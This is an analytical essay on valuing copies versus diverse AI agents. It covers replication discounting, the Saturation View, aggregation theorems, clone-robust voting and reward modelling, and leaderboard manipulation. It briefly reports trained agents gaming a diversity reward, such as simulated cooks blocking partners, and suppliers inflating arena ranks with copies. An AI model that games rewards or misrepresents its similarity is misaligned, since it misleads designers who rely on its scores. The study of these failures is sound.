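Kent imagines that Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and terminally ill. Their brains are healthy, and we have just enough time to scan them and continue their lives in software. We could run Alice's life *N* times, or run *N* different people's lives once each. All the lives would be equally good, and each would run on a sealed computer that affects nothing outside it. Alice's runs would be identical, and no copy of her would know about the others.

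One intuition, which Kent calls *replication inferiority*, is that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives. A stronger one, *replication futility*, is that they are worth no more than a single run. Returns usually diminish because people tire of having more of the same thing, such as oranges, but that doesn't apply here because nobody meets more than one Alice. Kent still finds it hard to escape the thought that a universe with a billion identical Alices is a less good thing to have created than one with a billion different people. He also says he would feel at best muted gratitude for a promise to repeat a future year of his own life.

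Fairness may also explain the intuition, since Alice gets *N* lives and Bob gets none. But fairness doesn't support the case for society V, because the designer isn't being unfair to an agent by never building it.

On replication futility, H is worth 10 and V is worth 10 + 9 + 8 = 27. Replication inferiority can favour V too, even if the discount is small. Suppose each further copy is worth a fixed fraction *δ* of the one before:

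H = 10(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + *δ*⁴ + *δ*⁵) and V = 27(1 + *δ*)

V is better when *δ* is below about 0.947, so discounting each copy by a little over 5% is enough. Kent doesn't propose a figure, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish one.

A rule that discounts only exact copies would be easy to evade by making small changes to each copy. Some philosophers hold that identical experiences are a single experience. Forethought's replies to critics point out that, on this view, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy that sees one background object in a different shade adds as much as a new life. Kent rules this out with a continuity principle. If a brief glitch barely changes how valuable a life is, then lives that differ only by such glitches should be worth about as much together as exact copies.

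We then need a way to measure the distance between lives. Kent argues that if the possible lives form a suitably limited space, then for any distance, however small, a large enough population must contain two lives closer together than that. The uncomfortable consequence is that the discount could apply to ordinary lives in a large enough future population, not only to deliberate copies.

Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, defends a similar principle, that things count for less the less distinct they are. He contrasts it with *value atomism*, the view that what a life adds to the world depends only on the life itself. One objection is that torturing a billion people must be far worse than torturing one. Chappell replies that we are picturing people with different memories and thoughts, and that the intuition is less clear if we picture a billion brains in vats with exactly the same experiences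 from start to finish. He admits that the principle has a disconcerting implication, that the suffering of nearly identical hens on factory farms would add up to less than we expect.

He also asks a digital person to imagine that 95 copies of it will share one future and five more will each have a different one. Would it rather improve the shared future or the other five? If we simply add up the gains, and each copy would gain equally, the first improvement is nineteen times as valuable. Preferring the second would show a strong commitment to diversity. Chappell finds no clear answer and leaves open whether the proportions should matter even if the absolute number of copies doesn't.

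### The Saturation View

Forethought's Saturation View provides both the measure of similarity and the ceiling. It gives each bearer of welfare, which may be a life or a single experience, a *type* that describes its character but not how good it is. A distance between types places similar ones close together in a landscape.

A bearer adds *intensity* to its own point in the landscape and, more weakly, to points nearby. If bearer *i* has type *t*ᵢ and positive welfare *u*ᵢ, the positive intensity at point *s* is

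*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *κ*(*d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) / *R*(*u*ᵢ))

Here *d* is the distance and *R* is how far the bearer reaches, which may be larger when the bearer's welfare is higher. The function *κ* is 1 at the bearer's own type, never rises with distance, and reaches 0 at *d* = *R*. Negative welfare produces a separate intensity, *I*⁻, in the same way.

A function *φ* then turns intensity into *illumination*. It is increasing, concave and bounded, starting at 0 and approaching 1 without reaching it. The value of the world is

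*W* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*

where *C*(*s*) is the most value available at point *s*. MacAskill compares this to lighting a colour wheel. The first lamps over a patch of red brighten it noticeably, but further lamps there add less and less, while the blues stay dark.

The formula can include both sorts of concavity. Replacing *u*ᵢ with a concave function of *u*ᵢ favours the worse-off, while the concavity of *φ* favours variety. This helps address a commenter's worry that the view would devote vast resources to creating one wealthy tycoon because that type of life is missing. With variety held fixed, inequality is never an improvement. MacAskill replies that welfare isn't part of a type, so making someone richer adds variety only if it also changes the character of their life.

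A toy version uses a three-by-three grid of nine types. Bearers whose welfare is almost zero belong to the centre cell and affect only that cell. Every other bearer spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonals. The function is *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

Suppose two bearers in a corner have welfare 3 and 5, and one in the middle of an adjoining side has welfare 6. The corner type reaches four cells and adds 2 units of intensity to each. The side type reaches six cells, including those four, and adds 1 unit to each. The four shared cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and the other two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, for a total of 4. A bearer in another corner with welfare −4 adds one unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, which subtracts 2 and brings the world's value to 2.

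No type reaches more than six cells, so a monoculture scores below 6 however many copies it contains. A varied world can reach all nine cells and approach a score of 9. H scores 5.45 if the best specialist belongs to the middle of the top side, and V scores 7.51 if its other two kinds belong to the two bottom corners. No number of copies of the best specialist would overtake V, whereas under the square-root rule enough copies would.

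Without a ceiling, enough copies would eventually beat any given varied world, even if their value grew only logarithmically, just as seventeen copies beat V under the square root. The ceiling also limits gambling, because a sure outcome worth *B* is better than any gamble whose chance of yielding anything is below *B* divided by the highest possible value.

### Six agents under the full theory

The toy grid makes the case for V look stronger than it is. In the version MacAskill prefers, each bearer lights only a tiny part of the landscape, and *φ* is almost a straight line until there are very many similar bearers. He suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling.

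We can work out how low that number would have to be for V to beat H with six agents each. Suppose V's three kinds don't overlap, all have the same ceiling, and *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *h*), where *h* is the welfare that brings a kind halfway to its ceiling. Then V beats H only if *h* is below about 359, the welfare of roughly 36 copies of the best specialist. If getting halfway took a trillion copies instead, H and V would each need about 170 billion agents before V became better.

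The view keeps restricted forms of the two principles that together favour copies:

- *Fixed-Type Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same bearers with the same types, and some have more welfare in the first while none has less, the first is better.
- *Fixed-Type Anonymity*: if two worlds contain the same number of bearers, with the same distribution of welfare levels and types, they are equally good.

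Fixed-Type Pareto holds because *φ* always increases, and Fixed-Type Anonymity holds because the two worlds it compares cover the landscape identically. By Fixed-Type Pareto, raising every agent's welfare in V to 10 is still an improvement. But the resulting world, V*, has three kinds of agent and H has only one, so Fixed-Type Anonymity doesn't imply that V* and H are equally good, and the argument from V to H fails at this step.

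### Diversity of lives or of experiences

Livermore's heteric welfarism counts diversity, along with welfare and equality, as something that makes an outcome better. He suggests measuring diversity with a version of Weitzman's index. It starts with any one life, adds the life nearest to it, then the life nearest to either of those, and so on, and diversity is the sum of these distances. V scores 2 if its kinds are all at distance 1 from each other, and H scores 0. This version can give a lower figure than the one described earlier, which takes the highest total. For three lives at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, Livermore's version gives 2 and the earlier version gives 3.

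The distances come from treating a life as a distribution over experiences. He suggests a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lives *P* and *Q* is

*d* = Σ (*P*ₓ − *Q*ₓ) log₂(*P*ₓ/*Q*ₓ)

where *P*ₓ is the share of life *P* that consists of experience *x*. If an algebraist spends 80% of its time proving and 20% reading, and a librarian does the reverse, they are 2.4 bits apart. If the librarian never proves anything, the distance is infinite. Strict specialists would therefore need a different distance, or a small allowance for experiences they never have.

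Livermore doesn't say how much weight diversity should get relative to welfare. If a designer adds *λ* times the index to total welfare, with V's kinds at distance 1, V ranks above H when *λ* is above 3. The index also doesn't depend on how well the rare lives go, provided they are good enough to count. Replacing one of H's copies with a librarian whose welfare is 0.1 adds as much diversity as replacing it with one whose welfare is 8. On the Saturation View, the first librarian would add much less than the second.

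Whether diversity is measured across lives or across experiences matters a great deal for rewarding specialists. Livermore imagines a world in which three people each have one experience of kind X, one of kind Y and one of kind Z. In a second world, each person has X once, but one also has Y and Z, another has Y twice, and the third has Z twice. Both worlds contain three experiences of each kind, so they are equally diverse when diversity is measured across experiences. Measured across lives, however, the first world has no diversity because all three lives are the same.

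G and V differ in the same way. If the agents' welfare comes from their work, both societies have 20, 18 and 16 units of the three kinds of experience. A rule that applies the square root to each kind of *experience* scores both at 12.71, so by that rule six copies of a generalist are as good as a team of specialists.

Livermore prefers to count whole lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and another begins. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences and other events within a life. He says that if whole lives were counted, the Saturation View would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off and would gain more. A designer who counts experiences avoids this favouritism but has no welfare-based reason to prefer specialists to versatile copies.

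### Copies somewhere else

A way of ranking populations is *separable* if individuals who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. A plain sum of welfare is separable, but a sum of the square roots of each kind's total welfare isn't. If there are no other agents, creating the best specialist adds 3.16 to the sum of square roots and creating a librarian with a welfare of 8 adds 2.83, so the specialist is the better choice. If six copies of the specialist already exist, a seventh adds only 0.62 and the librarian still adds 2.83, so the librarian is better, even though the choice doesn't affect the six copies.

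The standard objection is that whether to create someone shouldn't depend on how people lived in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise a form of this objection against a view that adds up the average welfare of each generation, because it makes the value of a new life depend on seemingly irrelevant facts about other lives. The Saturation View, which Tarsney helped to develop, also makes the value of a new life depend on such facts.

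MacAskill accepts the loss, because a world's variety depends on how its inhabitants differ from one another. He also argues that the loss is limited. In the toy version, a background population can't change which option is better if it lights none of the cells that either option would light. When reach is tiny, most small populations will meet this condition. And if trillions of exact replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed, he thinks that *would* be a reason to create something new instead.

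This defence works for distant aliens who are nothing like us, but less well for software, because copies of one commercial model may be running in thousands of data centres. A designer who counts them all needs to know what other companies are doing before deciding whether another agent is worth creating. Counting only the society's own agents is far more practical, but it ignores an identical agent in the next building.

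Infinite populations make the problem worse. Readers of Forethought's newsletter objected that in an infinite universe, every sort of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. Every region would then be at its ceiling, and nothing anyone did would make the world better or worse. In his draft, MacAskill suggests either accepting that a region at its ceiling can't be improved or using *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good life still adds an infinitesimal amount of value. He leans towards the second response, which would at least let the theory break ties between our actions.

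### Suffering that barely counts

If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more suffering of a familiar sort makes the world hardly any worse. Suppose a corner type in the toy grid already has 9,999 units of negative intensity in each of the four cells it reaches. Adding 40,000 more units of suffering roughly doubles the amount but lowers the world's value by only 0.0002. One new life with a welfare of 0.001 raises the value by about 0.001 if it is the first in the centre cell. The theory therefore implies that adding both the suffering and the one barely pleasant life is better than doing nothing.

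MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He could set the lower limit so astronomically low that the problem arises only with enormous numbers of near-copies. He also argues that any theory with a lower limit has a similar problem when it maximises expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain immense suffering already. Such a theory could favour a plan that creates one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't.

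The alternative is to add up suffering without any discount or limit, as Livermore would. He argues that a larger population of suffering beings is always worse than a smaller one, even if every life in it is the same. But if happiness has a ceiling, a tiny chance of enough mild suffering could then outweigh a near-certain paradise. MacAskill finds that unacceptable, since he wanted a ceiling partly to avoid such fanaticism.

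Livermore's treatment seems safer for an engineer. No designer will meet the quantities in the paradise case, but running a distressed agent many times is easy. If a faulty training task makes an agent suffer, an objective that discounts copies gives the engineer less reason to worry about the millionth run than about the first.

Discounting repeated happiness is less alarming but also strange. A commenter objected that one person's first taste of a new sweet could outweigh lives of bliss for any number of people, if enough others had already had the same bliss. This can happen with the toy function. In a single cell that already has 999 units, another unit of welfare adds about a millionth, while a pleasure of 0.01 in an empty cell adds almost 0.01. Another commenter, who has an identical twin, asked whether he now has less moral worth. The near-linear version of *φ* discounts a pair of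 twins only slightly, but the discount grows with the number of copies.

### Who draws the landscape

These results all depend on the distances between types. MacAskill treats the landscape as a structure that we may shape to fit our considered moral judgements, and doesn't claim to have discovered the distances. He leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support the landscape. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the view because the people who developed it calibrated it to intuitions they already held.

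Adjusting a theory to fit intuitions is ordinary practice in ethics, and Chappell defends it against the same charge of curve-fitting. But it weakens one advertised benefit of the Saturation View, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The view avoids it by assuming that barely good lives can cover only a limited part of the landscape. A commenter on Forethought's summary objected that such lives could be endlessly varied mixtures of joy and misery. If every difference counts, enough of these lives would be better than any smaller population of excellent lives. MacAskill can reply that those differences aren't worth having, or accept the conclusion for lives with great highs and lows, where he doesn't find it repugnant. The first reply makes the result depend on which differences he chooses to count.

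Kent thinks it plausible that any sensible measure of the distance between people would place any two people now alive infinitely far apart. He warns that other measures could become a coded way of dehumanising groups someone dislikes.

AI agents have no such protection by default, and many of them are near-copies. A supplier seeking a diversity bonus gains by exaggerating how unusual its product is, but if similarity also determines how much an agent's welfare counts, a company that runs a million agents gains by describing them as all alike. The designer could limit the damage by using the similarity matrix only to reward additional kinds of agent, and never to reduce the weight given to an existing agent's suffering.

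### The premise that each view gives up

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is the best-known argument for a plain sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) says that if every individual and the social planner rank gambles by expected utility, the Pareto principle leads to a utilitarian ranking. *Measure of Morality* (2025) assumes that society ranks gambles by expected utility and that every combination of individual welfare levels occurs in some possible outcome. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too (*Pareto indifference*), and that if some individuals prefer the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first (*strong Pareto*). A further premise, impartiality, gives everyone equal weight in the sum.

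The main step is to consider a coin toss between any two outcomes. Each agent's expected welfare is the average of its welfare in the two. Some outcome without risk gives every agent exactly that average, so every agent is indifferent between it and the coin toss, and society must be indifferent too. The social value of the average is therefore the average of the two social values, which means social value can't be a curved function of the agents' welfare and must be a weighted sum.

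Applying a square root to each agent's welfare violates Pareto indifference for gambles. An agent that is indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 4 or 16 adds 3.16 to the total with the sure 10, but an average of 3 with the gamble.

The Saturation View keeps expected utility, so it must violate Pareto indifference too. It does so for gambles even when agents' types stay fixed, because *φ* is also a curve. If agents can change type and remain the same individuals, the view violates Pareto indifference even without a gamble. All six agents have a welfare of 10 in both V* and H, yet the view can rank V* higher.

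| View | What it changes | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation View | near-copies add less, up to a ceiling | Pareto indifference, and strong Pareto when types can change |
| Livermore | varied experience counts as well as welfare | Pareto indifference and strong Pareto |
| Chappell | a life's contribution depends on the other lives | Pareto indifference, and the atomism behind it |
| Kent's replication inferiority | later copies count for less | impartiality between copies |
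| Kent's replication futility | later copies add nothing | impartiality between copies, unless they are all one life |

Chappell also considers a principle from Michael Huemer that applies even when the two worlds being compared would contain different individuals. Under this principle, one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer it out of self-interest. Chappell thinks the principle is appealing because of the idea that a bad outcome must be bad *for* someone. But someone who believes in maximising total welfare can't rely on that idea, because they think failing to create a huge happy population would be wrong even if nobody who existed was worse off as a result. Their reason for creating those people must be impersonal, and Chappell argues that impersonal reasons might as well include diversity.

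That is a good reply to a utilitarian who wants to fill a data centre with copies, but not to an existing agent that loses welfare for the sake of variety.

Weakening Harsanyi's other assumptions doesn't make much room for diversity. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops the assumptions that preferences are continuous and that any two options are comparable, but for a finite population its ranking still follows expected total utility. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly must stay close to a weighted sum. A designer who almost always follows the agents' unanimous preferences therefore can't also give diversity a large weight of its own.

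The one way to favour V and keep every premise is to count what its agents gain from living in a mixed society. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) points out that Harsanyi's sum is over people's whole utilities, including their concern for others. If each agent in V would gain more than one unit from the mix, and the example's numbers left that gain out, V's total would rise above 60. The objective would then need no diversity term, because variety would be good for the agents themselves. But a designer chooses much of what agents care about. Training six agents to enjoy variety would make V better for them without showing that V was worth choosing over H in the first place.

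## Giving specialists a say in collective decisions

An agent society may let its members vote on decisions such as which project to start next or which of several answers to submit. *Social choice* is the study of rules that turn many individuals' preferences into one decision, and the rule can matter as much as the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

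Copies can distort a vote in two ways. The ballot can include near-identical options, such as two versions of one program, or near-identical agents can cast most of the votes. A voting rule that handles copied options well may do nothing about copied voters, so a designer has to deal with each problem separately.

### Copied options on the ballot

Suppose five agents choose between writing a proof (A) and writing a program (B). Three prefer A and two prefer B. In a *Borda count*, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds B′, a slightly worse version of the same program, which every agent ranks just below B.

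| Agents | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | A, B, B′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| two | B, B′, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although no agent has changed its mind about A and B. Other rules have the opposite fault. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. If the group picks the option with the most first places, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

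Tideman (1987) turned this problem into a test in *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules*. A set of options are *clones* if no voter ranks an option from outside the set between any of them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a given option outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins, though it may change which clone wins.

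Tideman also proposed *ranked pairs*, a rule that almost always passes. It compares the options two at a time and accepts the results from largest margin to smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. All five agents prefer B to B′, and three prefer A to both, so A wins with or without B′. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) added a way of breaking ties that removes the remaining exceptions.

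A stronger requirement, *composition consistency*, is that a rule should choose between sets of clones as if each set were one option, and then use everyone's votes to choose within the winning set. Suppose 27% of the diners put the upper floor of the Chinese restaurant first and 25% put the ground floor first, while the 48% who want Indian food would rather sit on the ground floor if they have to eat Chinese. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, is independent of clones and correctly picks the Chinese restaurant. But it eliminates the ground floor first, so everyone sits upstairs, although 73% prefer the ground floor. A society choosing between several versions of a program could make the same mistake, because the agents who wanted a different program would have no say in which version it gets.

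### Training on human comparisons

Copied options also matter when nobody holds a formal vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a *reward model* that scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. The standard method assumes that people prefer answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*))

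where *r* is the score, and looks for the scores that best fit the comparisons. When people disagree, this amounts to a vote. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explain that the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the others, which is very close to a Borda count.

They show what goes wrong using an example with three answers and three types of people, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The table gives the share of comparisons each answer wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

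| Answer | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Total | Total after someone copies *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer *a* has the highest total until someone adds a copy of *c*. Because *b* usually beats *c* and *a* usually loses to *c*, the copy helps *b* more, and *b* moves into first place.

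Engineers could merge exact copies before training, but two answers from a language model are more likely to differ by a synonym or a turn of phrase. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define *approximate clones* as answers that are very close by some measure, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that represent them. They assume that people value nearby answers almost equally. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance *δ*, there is a distance *ε* such that adding an answer within *ε* of an existing one changes no score by more than *δ* and gives the two near-copies scores within *δ* of each other. The standard method fails this test even when the data reflect people's preferences perfectly.

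Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the possible answers fill a square and the data contain answers at three of its corners, the answer at the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. Adding a near-copy of one of those two gives the original and the copy a combined weight of 0.42, and the remaining weights hardly change.

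If *a*, *b* and *c* in the example each start with a weight of one third, *c* and its copy share *c*'s third. The weighted win rates therefore stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and *a* stays in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones in general.

They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a small language model. The same model played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies, and then art did. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed. The test used only one prompt and simulated readers, and the researchers don't claim to know how common such near-copies are in real training data.

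The weights also depend on the distance measure and on what counts as a possible answer. A strange answer far from all the others gets a large weight because so much of the space is closest to it. Results against that answer then count heavily even if nobody would want it. Designers face the same difficulty when they fill in a similarity matrix for agents.

### Suppliers that enter the same model twice

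An engineer might choose specialists from a public *arena*, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that adding copies of other companies' models could raise a model's rank by up to 15 places.

A company can also gain by entering copies of its own model, even if all users have the same tastes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the lottery-ticket effect. Each copy collects its own limited set of votes, so one may get lucky, and the company benefits from whichever does best. If two companies have equally good models, entering one twice raises that company's chance of coming first from one half to two thirds.

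Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models. If users' votes order the models differently, those models all get the lowest of their scores. This stops a copy from outscoring the original by luck, and the most a company can gain from copies shrinks as the number of votes grows. The company doesn't have to admit that its models are copies, which is useful when nobody outside it can check.

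### Nine provers, four programmers and one librarian

Now suppose the options are all distinct but many of the voters are copies. A society has nine provers, four programmers and one librarian, and agents of the same kind always vote alike. A proposal needs more than half of the total voting weight to pass.

| Weighting | Provers | Programmers | Librarian | Who can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
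| by head | 9 | 4 | 1 | the provers alone |
| by kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | any two kinds |
| by square root of numbers | 3 | 2 | 1 | the provers with either other kind |

The provers decide everything if every agent has one vote, whereas no kind of agent can decide alone if every kind has one vote. With square-root weights, the provers have exactly half the total weight, so they can block any proposal but can't pass one alone. The programmers have twice the librarian's weight but no more power, because each can pass a proposal only together with the provers.

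The usual argument for square-root weights comes from councils of national delegates. If a country's citizens vote independently and each side is equally likely to win, the chance that one citizen decides the national result is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Weighting each delegate by the square root of their country's population then gives citizens of large and small countries about the same influence. Copies of an agent don't vote independently, so this argument doesn't apply to them. A designer could still choose square-root weights, but should justify them as a compromise.

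Voting by kind and voting by square root both fail if agents can change their titles. When each kind has one vote, the provers can call themselves algebraists, geometers and logicians, which gives them three votes out of five. With square-root weights, they need only one new title to get a majority, because eight provers and one "lemma specialist" have a combined weight of about 3.83, against 3 for everyone else.

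When each agent has one vote, a supplier can't gain votes by inventing new titles for its agents, but it can by running more copies of them. The librarian's supplier could take control by running 14 librarians. It would need 26 under square-root weights, and no number would be enough if each kind of agent had one vote.

No weighting based only on titles and numbers can resist both tricks. For new titles to make no difference, a group of *m* + *n* agents must have the same weight as separate groups of *m* and *n* combined, so weight must be proportional to numbers. For new copies to make no difference, a group must have the same weight whatever its size, and only a weight of zero meets both conditions.

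To keep near-identical agents from gaining extra votes, an engineer can measure how similar the agents are and divide each agent's vote by the sum of its similarities to all the agents, itself included. Nine identical provers then have one vote between them. If they take nine different titles and tests find a similarity of 0.99 between each pair, they still have only about 1.01 votes in total. But a supplier can gain votes by making its agents look different in the tests.

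### Voting under false identities

People who vote online can sometimes open several accounts, which has much the same effect as running extra copies of an agent. Researchers call a voting rule *false-name-proof* if nobody ever gains by voting more than once. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that majority rule isn't false-name-proof.

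Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider the simplest manipulation, casting the same ballot again. They show that if voters can never gain by repeating a ballot or by abstaining, an extra copy of a ballot can't change the result. A voter who has cast that ballot must like the original result at least as much as the result with the extra copy, or they would gain by repeating it. A new voter with the same preferences must like the result with the extra copy at least as much as the original, or they would gain by abstaining. Since both voters rank the options in the same strict order, the two results must be the same.

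Such a rule considers which ballots agents cast, but not how many agents cast each one. It therefore treats nine provers, four programmers and one librarian as three voters, without anyone having to classify them. The drawback is that when some agents prefer A and others prefer B, the ballots provide no basis for choosing between them. The rule must either favour one option in advance, such as the status quo, or choose at random.

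Letting a voting rule use chance doesn't help much if the rule must also treat all options alike and never reward extra votes or abstention. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) shows that such a rule may sometimes pick an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree, even if they are split 100 to 1.

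Wagman and Conitzer get a better result by assuming that extra votes cost something. Let *c* be the cost of one extra vote as a fraction of what a voter gains if its side wins. If both sides have some support, their rule chooses the leading option with probability

1/2 + *c* × (the margin in votes), up to a maximum of 1

If *c* is 0.1 and the provers outvote everyone else by 9 to 5, they win 90% of the time. In a large electorate, the rule almost always chooses the majority's option. But if voters can share the cost of extra votes, a rule that still deters extra votes has to be much less responsive to the vote count, and the provers' chance of winning falls to about 56%. With the same *c* and between a third and two thirds of voters on each side, this less responsive rule chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

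Agents from the same supplier could easily share costs, and an extra copy may cost very little compared with what is at stake. If a copy costs a thousandth of the stakes, then even under the more responsive rule, the majority's option isn't certain to win until its margin reaches 500 votes.

There are better rules for a series of separate yes-or-no questions. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on choosing a set of items when each voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on the others. A rule can then include every item that at least one voter wants, or only the items that all voters want, and adding copies of a voter doesn't change the result of either. A mathematics workspace could put any paper that an agent asks for on its reading list, and publish a proof only if every agent accepts it. But a single eccentric agent could fill the reading list or block the proof.

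An engineer who controls the whole society can avoid most of these difficulties by settling the list of voters before a vote. The research matters more when outside suppliers or the agents themselves can add copies.

### Committees and reserved seats

Sometimes a society needs several winners, such as three agents to plan its work. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could similarly present a few answers that together reflect what people want. Suppose the fourteen agents elect three planners and each agent approves only of candidates of its own kind. Three rules then score the possible committees differently:

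- *Plain approval* gives a committee one point each time an agent approves of a member.
- *Proportional approval voting* gives it one point for the first member an agent approves of, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third.
- The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* gives it one point for each agent who approves of at least one member.

| Provers, programmers, librarians | Plain approval | Proportional approval | Chamberlin–Courant |
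|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 27 | 16.5 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 22 | 17.5 | 13 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Plain approval gives the provers all three seats. Proportional approval gives the programmers one, roughly in line with their numbers. The librarian, however, isn't certain of a seat until the committee has fourteen members, as many as the society. Proportional representation therefore protects only minorities that are large enough. It also still rewards copying, since ninety provers would again win all three seats.

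The Chamberlin–Courant rule would still choose one agent of each kind, because provers who already have one prover elected gain nothing from a second. New titles don't affect the result, since the rule uses only the ballots. But copies can win an extra seat by coordinating their votes. If five provers approve only of one prover and the other four approve only of another, the provers win two seats, the programmers win one and the librarian loses its seat.

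A designer can also reserve a seat for each kind and choose the highest-scoring committee that meets this requirement. With five seats and plain approval, the provers would get three seats instead of five, and the committee's score would fall from 45 to 32. Reserved seats guarantee a range of specialists more directly than either of the other rules. However, they depend on titles, so provers who call themselves three different kinds could claim three reserved seats. Requirements can also conflict. If only the provers use a certain company's model, a committee of three can't include both one agent of each kind and two agents that use that company's model.

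### The case for one agent, one vote

Whether copies should have fewer votes depends on what the votes are for. If the agents are voting on a question of fact, their votes are evidence, and nine copies that always agree provide no more evidence than one. Giving each kind one vote is then more accurate than giving each agent one, if the kinds are about equally reliable and their errors are unrelated. But if the provers are right 95% of the time and the others only 60%, one vote per kind lowers the society's accuracy from 95% to about 82%.

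Conitzer and colleagues note that a common democratic requirement is *anonymity*, which means that swapping two voters' ballots must never change the result. This rules out any weighted voting. They suggest that builders of AI systems might relax the requirement when some evaluators have more experience than others, or when evaluators influence one another. Relaxing it seems right for questions of fact.

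Votes can also protect the voters' interests. If the agents have welfare, a proposal that makes nine provers worse off causes nine losses, however similar the provers are, and giving them a single vote would treat those losses as one. We don't make identical twins, or people who agree, share a vote. Weighting votes by similarity would also penalise agreement, because agents who persuaded one another with good arguments could lose influence by becoming more alike.

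Equal votes let whoever creates the most agents control the outcome. The best protection is probably to limit who can add voters, rather than to reduce the votes of existing agents. A designer could require the society's approval before a new copy gets a vote, and require every kind of agent to agree to some decisions, such as shutting down a whole kind. If the agents have no welfare, they have no interests of their own to protect, so the designer can choose whichever rule best serves the people who use the society's work.

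### A fair vote can end diversity

Limits on the power of copies protect the specialists that a society already has, but they give it no reason to add more kinds. A society of fourteen provers can satisfy any of these rules. The limits also do not stop a varied society from voting to become uniform. Suppose all six agents in society V care only about output, and someone proposes retraining them as copies of the best specialist. Output would rise from 54 to 60, so all six would vote in favour. The proposal would pass whether votes were counted by head, by kind or by square root. Rules that resist false identities would also adopt the proposal, or at least favour it, because the vote is unanimous and there are only two options.

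A designer who values diversity as an end would have to count it separately in the decision. Conitzer and colleagues describe systems in which the "voters" are ethical principles that rank the options, and diversity among specialists could be one of those principles. Giving it a vote is another way of adding a diversity term, and the designer still has to decide how many agents' votes it should outweigh.

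## Testing whether a diversity reward produced real specialists

Agents rewarded for diversity learn to raise their diversity score, and becoming different kinds of specialists is seldom the easiest way to do that. The clearest evidence comes from research on training partners, where a reward for being different taught simulated cooks to block each other's way to the plates.

### Rewarding teams that can't mix

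Agents that train only with copies of themselves (*self-play*) settle on arbitrary habits, or *conventions*. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a cook that expects onions from the right and may not react properly when a human partner brings them from the left. An agent that has trained with many different partners should cope better, so researchers want ways to produce partners that really differ.

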